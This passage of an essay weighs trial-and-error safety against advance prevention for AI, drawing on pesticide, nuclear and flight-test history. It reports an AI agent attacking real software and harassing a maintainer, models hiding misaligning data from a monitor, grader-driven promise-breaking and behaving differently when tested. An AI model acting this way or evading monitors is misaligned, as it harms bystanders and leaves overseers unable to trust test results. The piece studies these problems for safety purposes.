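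It is also unclear how gradual the change will be. Christiano sees nothing in foreseeable training methods that requires a sudden jump in intelligence, because developers can keep training a system to behave well as its abilities grow. Yudkowsky thinks a smooth process can still be too fast. For example, the German army crossed the French border one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its forts between the first and the last. The useful comparison is therefore between how quickly AI improves and how quickly people can find and repair its faults. Boeing and the FAA did not fix the 737 MAX's software before a second crash, even though the fault was not growing more dangerous while they worked.

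Christiano is nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about whether people will act on the lessons they learn. He thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. A contributor to the online essay and discussion *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* similarly distinguishes optimists, who often ask whether people *could* solve alignment, from pessimists, who ask whether they *will*.

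OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests in July 2026 is some direct evidence of how AI companies treat warnings. Kokotajlo also describes war games in which people played the heads of AI companies. In several of them, the AI systems told their chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down. The executives refused because they feared a competitor would overtake them. A game is weak evidence about real executives, who would have more time and better advice. But real executives would also have to worry about competitors if their company stopped alone.

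## What could take the place of crashes

If an AI failure would be unrecoverable, people have to learn how to prevent it without waiting for it to happen. Scholars argued about a similar problem involving pesticides, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons in the 1980s and 1990s. Flight testers have a method for approaching a limit without crossing it. AI researchers have also begun to cause failures on purpose in models too weak to do much harm.

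### The older debate about trial and error

In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people become safer mainly through trial and error. He opposed the demand that nobody try a new technology until its makers have proved it harmless, which he called trial without error. If a government bans a drug because it might harm a few patients, the patients the drug would have saved die. Wildavsky usually preferred *resilience* (the ability to recover from harm) to *anticipation* (the attempt to predict and prevent it), because people predict badly.

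Some American regulators have aimed for a risk of no more than one in a million. This is strict, according to Econlib, because each of us has roughly that chance of dying in any given hour.

Aviation is good evidence for Wildavsky's view. Airliners became safe through experience in flight, and a rule that required proof of safety beforehand would have kept the first jets on the ground. The main objection is that resilience does not help after an unrecoverable failure.

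Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, looked for a middle way. They gave four reasons why trial and error works poorly for some hazards. A single trial can expose the whole planet to the hazard, and some damage is irreversible. Evidence of harm may take decades to appear, as it did with the insecticide DDT. There are also too many possible hazards to monitor, including more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

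They expected to find that American regulators had done their job badly, but they found no catastrophe and a fairly intelligent process. Regulators were using parts of five strategies: limiting the damage a failure could do, assuming the worst when they were unsure, testing in advance, dealing with the most serious risks first, and learning from the errors that happened anyway. They came closest to using all five in genetic engineering. In the mid-1970s people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. Scientists worked under special rules and safeguards, and by 1988 they had done thousands of experiments with no known harm to anyone's health.

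Even plain trial and error had worked better for pesticides than Morone and Woodhouse expected, though slowly. Beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that sprayed orchards were killing their bees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers to spray only after the blossom was over. Growers could take twenty years to learn this because they could still change the spraying schedule after bees had died.

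*Averting Catastrophe* is weakest in its evidence of success. Morone and Woodhouse said that Americans might have been lucky or that some of the harm might not have appeared yet, and they admitted that the ecosystem had been "more forgiving than reasonably might be expected". Regulators can't count on conditions being that forgiving with a new technology. Of the five strategies, limiting the damage matters most for AI, because it keeps failures recoverable.

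Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 about organisations that cannot rely on trial and error, because their first serious error might leave them no chance to try again, and so must run "trials without errors". Wildavsky had used almost the same phrase for a policy he thought foolish, but La Porte and Consolini believed that some organisations came close to achieving it. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, describes the examples, including American air traffic control and Navy aircraft carriers. These *high-reliability organisations* had technical experts, stable processes and leaders who put safety first. The essay *High reliability organizations* adds to this list backup channels, constant training, authority for the people closest to a danger, and practice in imagining failures.

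Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested this optimism on the organisations that handled American nuclear weapons, which had the strongest reasons to be careful. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence of his base, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal to launch, and an officer stopped nuclear-armed fighters as they were heading for take-off.

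Leveson and colleagues observe that people can read Sagan's cases as a sign that the country was lucky, or that its defences were strong, since no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. A close call shows that some barriers failed and at least one held, but not how many were left. Sagan's evidence therefore doesn't establish the odds of a disaster, but it does refute any claim that these organisations had eliminated serious errors.

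Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the model organisations were running trials without errors. Air traffic controllers make errors, but they keep aircraft far enough apart to correct an error before it causes a collision. The helicopter route beside Reagan National Airport left too little distance for that, even though researchers had once held up American air traffic control as an example of high reliability. An AI company copying high-reliability organisations would also need stable processes, which are hard to maintain when it replaces its main product every few months.

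### How flight testers approach a limit

O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former Air Force flight test engineer, recommends in *The Right Stuff for AI* that developers borrow from flight testing. Every aircraft has an *envelope*, the range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions in which it can fly safely. Testers start in the middle of the envelope, where they trust the design most. They taxi slowly, then fast. The first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Later flights move outwards in small steps, and the results set the limits for ordinary pilots.

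One danger they look for is flutter. Above a certain speed, the air can make a wing vibrate more and more violently until it breaks. Testers fly well below that speed, shake the wing slightly and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If the result matches the engineers' prediction, the testers fly a little faster. Near the limit, the vibration usually takes longer to fade, which gives the crew time to slow down.

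The method depends on engineers knowing the physics well enough to predict roughly where the limit is, and on testers being able to measure how close they are to it and turn back. Test pilots died where these conditions were missing, and O'Connor calls the history of flight testing long and often lethal. But each accident killed at most one crew, and other crews went on testing.

AI developers have little that corresponds to the physics. They can forecast how a model's average performance will improve with more computing power, but they cannot reliably predict when a particular ability or motive will appear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

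AI developers can measure some safety margins. For example, they can score how well a model hacks into computers and decide in advance what score would require stronger safeguards. But nobody has an equally good measure of how close a model is to turning against its developers. A deceptive model might also hide the signs from the people testing it, which a wing can't do with its vibrations.

For now, developers can usually turn back by shutting a model down or returning to an older one, which is how they most resemble flight testers. But when OpenAI withdrew a model in July 2026, it at first missed one version. An unrecoverable failure would remove the ability to turn back, so developers need to recognise the limit before they reach it.

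O'Connor accepts that an AI system's envelope is much harder to map, particularly if the system keeps learning. He leaves open whether the difficulty is inherent in AI, comes from poor instruments, or exists because the field lacks aviation's decades of experience. Better research could remedy the last two.

### Causing failures on purpose

Researchers can try to gain some of that experience early by making a small model fail and studying it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. Developers screen training data for harmful content, partly because earlier research showed that a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, may start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers wanted to know whether data could pass the screen and still cause this broader misbehavior.

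Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, was given the job of writing training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor as often as it needed, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

One success proves that such data exists, and Anthropic can use the examples to improve its monitors. The experiment does not show how often harmless-looking data misaligns a model by accident, because Claude searched for it deliberately and could practise on the monitor. It also does not show that the same stories would corrupt a much larger model or get past a company's other defences. If Claude had failed, that would have been weak evidence of safety, since a more capable model might have succeeded.

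*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a different failure. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. The two habits look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

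The researchers, from the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The measure is the difference between them:

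$$\text{gap} = P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards finishing}) - P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap, because it would side with OpenAI's leaders in both cases. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
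|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty seemed to depend on being rewarded.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward. On coding style, where neither choice was wrong, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

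For larger systems, these results are more useful than a single alarming transcript because they show a tendency growing as training continues, and developers could repeat the measurement on each new model. But Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and o3's trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The models also hadn't received the safety training that a released model gets. The study could not determine what a much more capable reward-seeker would do once no grader had any power over it, which is the case that matters most for the first critical try.

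Researchers can also learn about larger systems by testing whether remedies developed on smaller ones still work. Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten common failures, including deception and flattery. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This gives some support to the view that lessons transfer, but 4.5 times is a modest step, and researchers could still safely study the larger model. Anthropic also cautions that its tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

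Laboratory failures sometimes resemble real ones. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers to look for AI agents working against people, and also described a case outside the laboratory. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### When a model suspects a test

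De Havilland trusted a cabin test that did not resemble an aircraft in service. AI developers have a further problem, because a model may notice that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines some models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the research found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

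A model can consider that it might be being tested without believing it or behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own figure for the same model is lower because it covers only cases where awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that this happened in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% in three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction.

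The missing estimate matters a great deal. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects a share $r$ of tests, and misbehaves at a rate $m$ when it thinks the situation is real, then testers will see:

$$\text{observed rate} = (1 - r)\,m$$

With $r$ at 96% and $m$ at 5%, testers would observe a rate of 0.2%, or about two cases in 1,000 tests, while real use could produce about 50 in 1,000 tasks. If the model behaved the same whether or not it recognized a test, the tests would be no less informative. A model that suspected it was always being tested, even in real use, might behave well in both settings, at least until something convinced it that the situation was real.

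Some methods partly avoid the problem. Højmark and colleagues trained false beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the instructions, because a model might recognise an odd instruction as a test. Developers can also build tests from records of real work, or try to suppress a model's suspicion by adjusting its internal activity. Each method makes a test more informative, but testers still have to judge how well it worked without knowing how the model would behave if it were certain nobody was watching.

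The opposite mistake can hurt people directly. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, and had given it internet access. The model tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

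Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believed nothing in the test was real. Their results support this, since a model that can persuade itself that real people are simulated could do the same after release.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before it resumed most of its testing around the start of October. OpenAI had restarted its tests within two days of its July repairs. AISI lost weeks of testing during its pause, while companies continued to release new models.

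### Releasing in stages

If tests cannot fully represent use, a developer can make early use more like a test by releasing a system to a few people first. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual adoption supports this approach, and AI companies already do a version of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model that the company released in two forms on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, with safeguards that blocked certain work in biology and computer security. Claude Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic gave direct access only to people and organisations it had vetted.

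Restricting access can hinder legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards block some harmless requests, and a researcher without special access may have to wait or use a weaker tool. A small first stage is also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

A more serious limitation is that these stages mostly protect against people who would misuse a model, and do little about failures before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in. To guard against those failures, companies would have to apply the same gradual approach in their own laboratories, giving a new model little access at first and more as its record improved.

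Near misses elsewhere can inform these decisions. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the summer's incidents, but it still released the model. Such a change shows that a company is paying attention, though outsiders can't tell what estimate would have stopped the release.

### Keeping actions reversible

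In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about new technologies. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so established that changing it is difficult. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that would stay easy to correct. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law review article, finds that the dilemma is much worse for some technologies than others. Societies have managed risks more easily when they understood what would cause the harm, even if the technology was new. By that standard AI is a hard case, because researchers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

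For an AI agent, reversibility would mean working on copies of files, keeping backups, and asking a person before it spends money, publishes anything or changes its own permissions. It would also mean that hospitals, banks and governments could still work without it. All of this takes time and staff, and an agent that must keep asking for approval loses much of its commercial advantage over a human worker.

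It can also be hard to tell which actions are reversible. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody could undo the copying of its private code. A long series of small, reversible decisions to rely on AI could leave a society unable to switch it off. Anthropic's Risk Report sensibly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, but it should set a higher standard for preventing irreversible harm. For both kinds of threat, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from the main kinds of misalignment it considers.

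### Waiting for proof of safety

The most cautious option is not to build a dangerous system until somebody can show it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for an international halt. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

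The Hastings Center's *“Off Ramps Rather than Barricades” in Governance of Emerging Technologies* describes a 2016 article in *Science* that found precaution compatible with support for science, disputing critics who often call it panic. The article discussed gene drives, a technique for spreading an altered gene through a wild population. As the Hastings Center title suggests, a cautious policy can let research continue while leaving places to stop. Stirling (2016) argues that much criticism of precaution owes more to powerful interests' influence on regulation than to any fault in the idea, and that regulators can combine precaution with ordinary risk assessment where the risks are well understood.

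Wildavsky's objection still applies, because a halt would delay any medicines and other benefits that advanced AI might bring, and some people would die waiting. That harm is large, but people could end a halt if they came to regret it, and they could not undo a permanent loss of control. Enforcement may be the bigger problem. If a single company stopped, its competitors could continue without it, and countries that agreed to stop would need a way to check on one another.

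Supporters of a halt would also have to decide what counts as showing that a system is safe. Anthropic's August report shows the kind of evidence a developer can offer now. The company concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, widespread misalignment that it has failed to notice. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to make models misaligned, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each kind of evidence alone supports only a judgement of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify the stronger conclusion only if they don't share a weakness. If models can recognise tests, for example, both the current results and the reassuring record of earlier models could be misleading.

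If regulators accepted that argument as proof, a halt would change little. If they demanded the one-in-a-billion failure rate that the FAA expects of critical aircraft systems, no amount of testing before deployment could satisfy them. The Future of Life Institute's statement leaves the standard to scientific consensus. Researchers who disagree as much as Yudkowsky and Marks are unlikely to reach one soon, so governments would have to choose a level of proof themselves.
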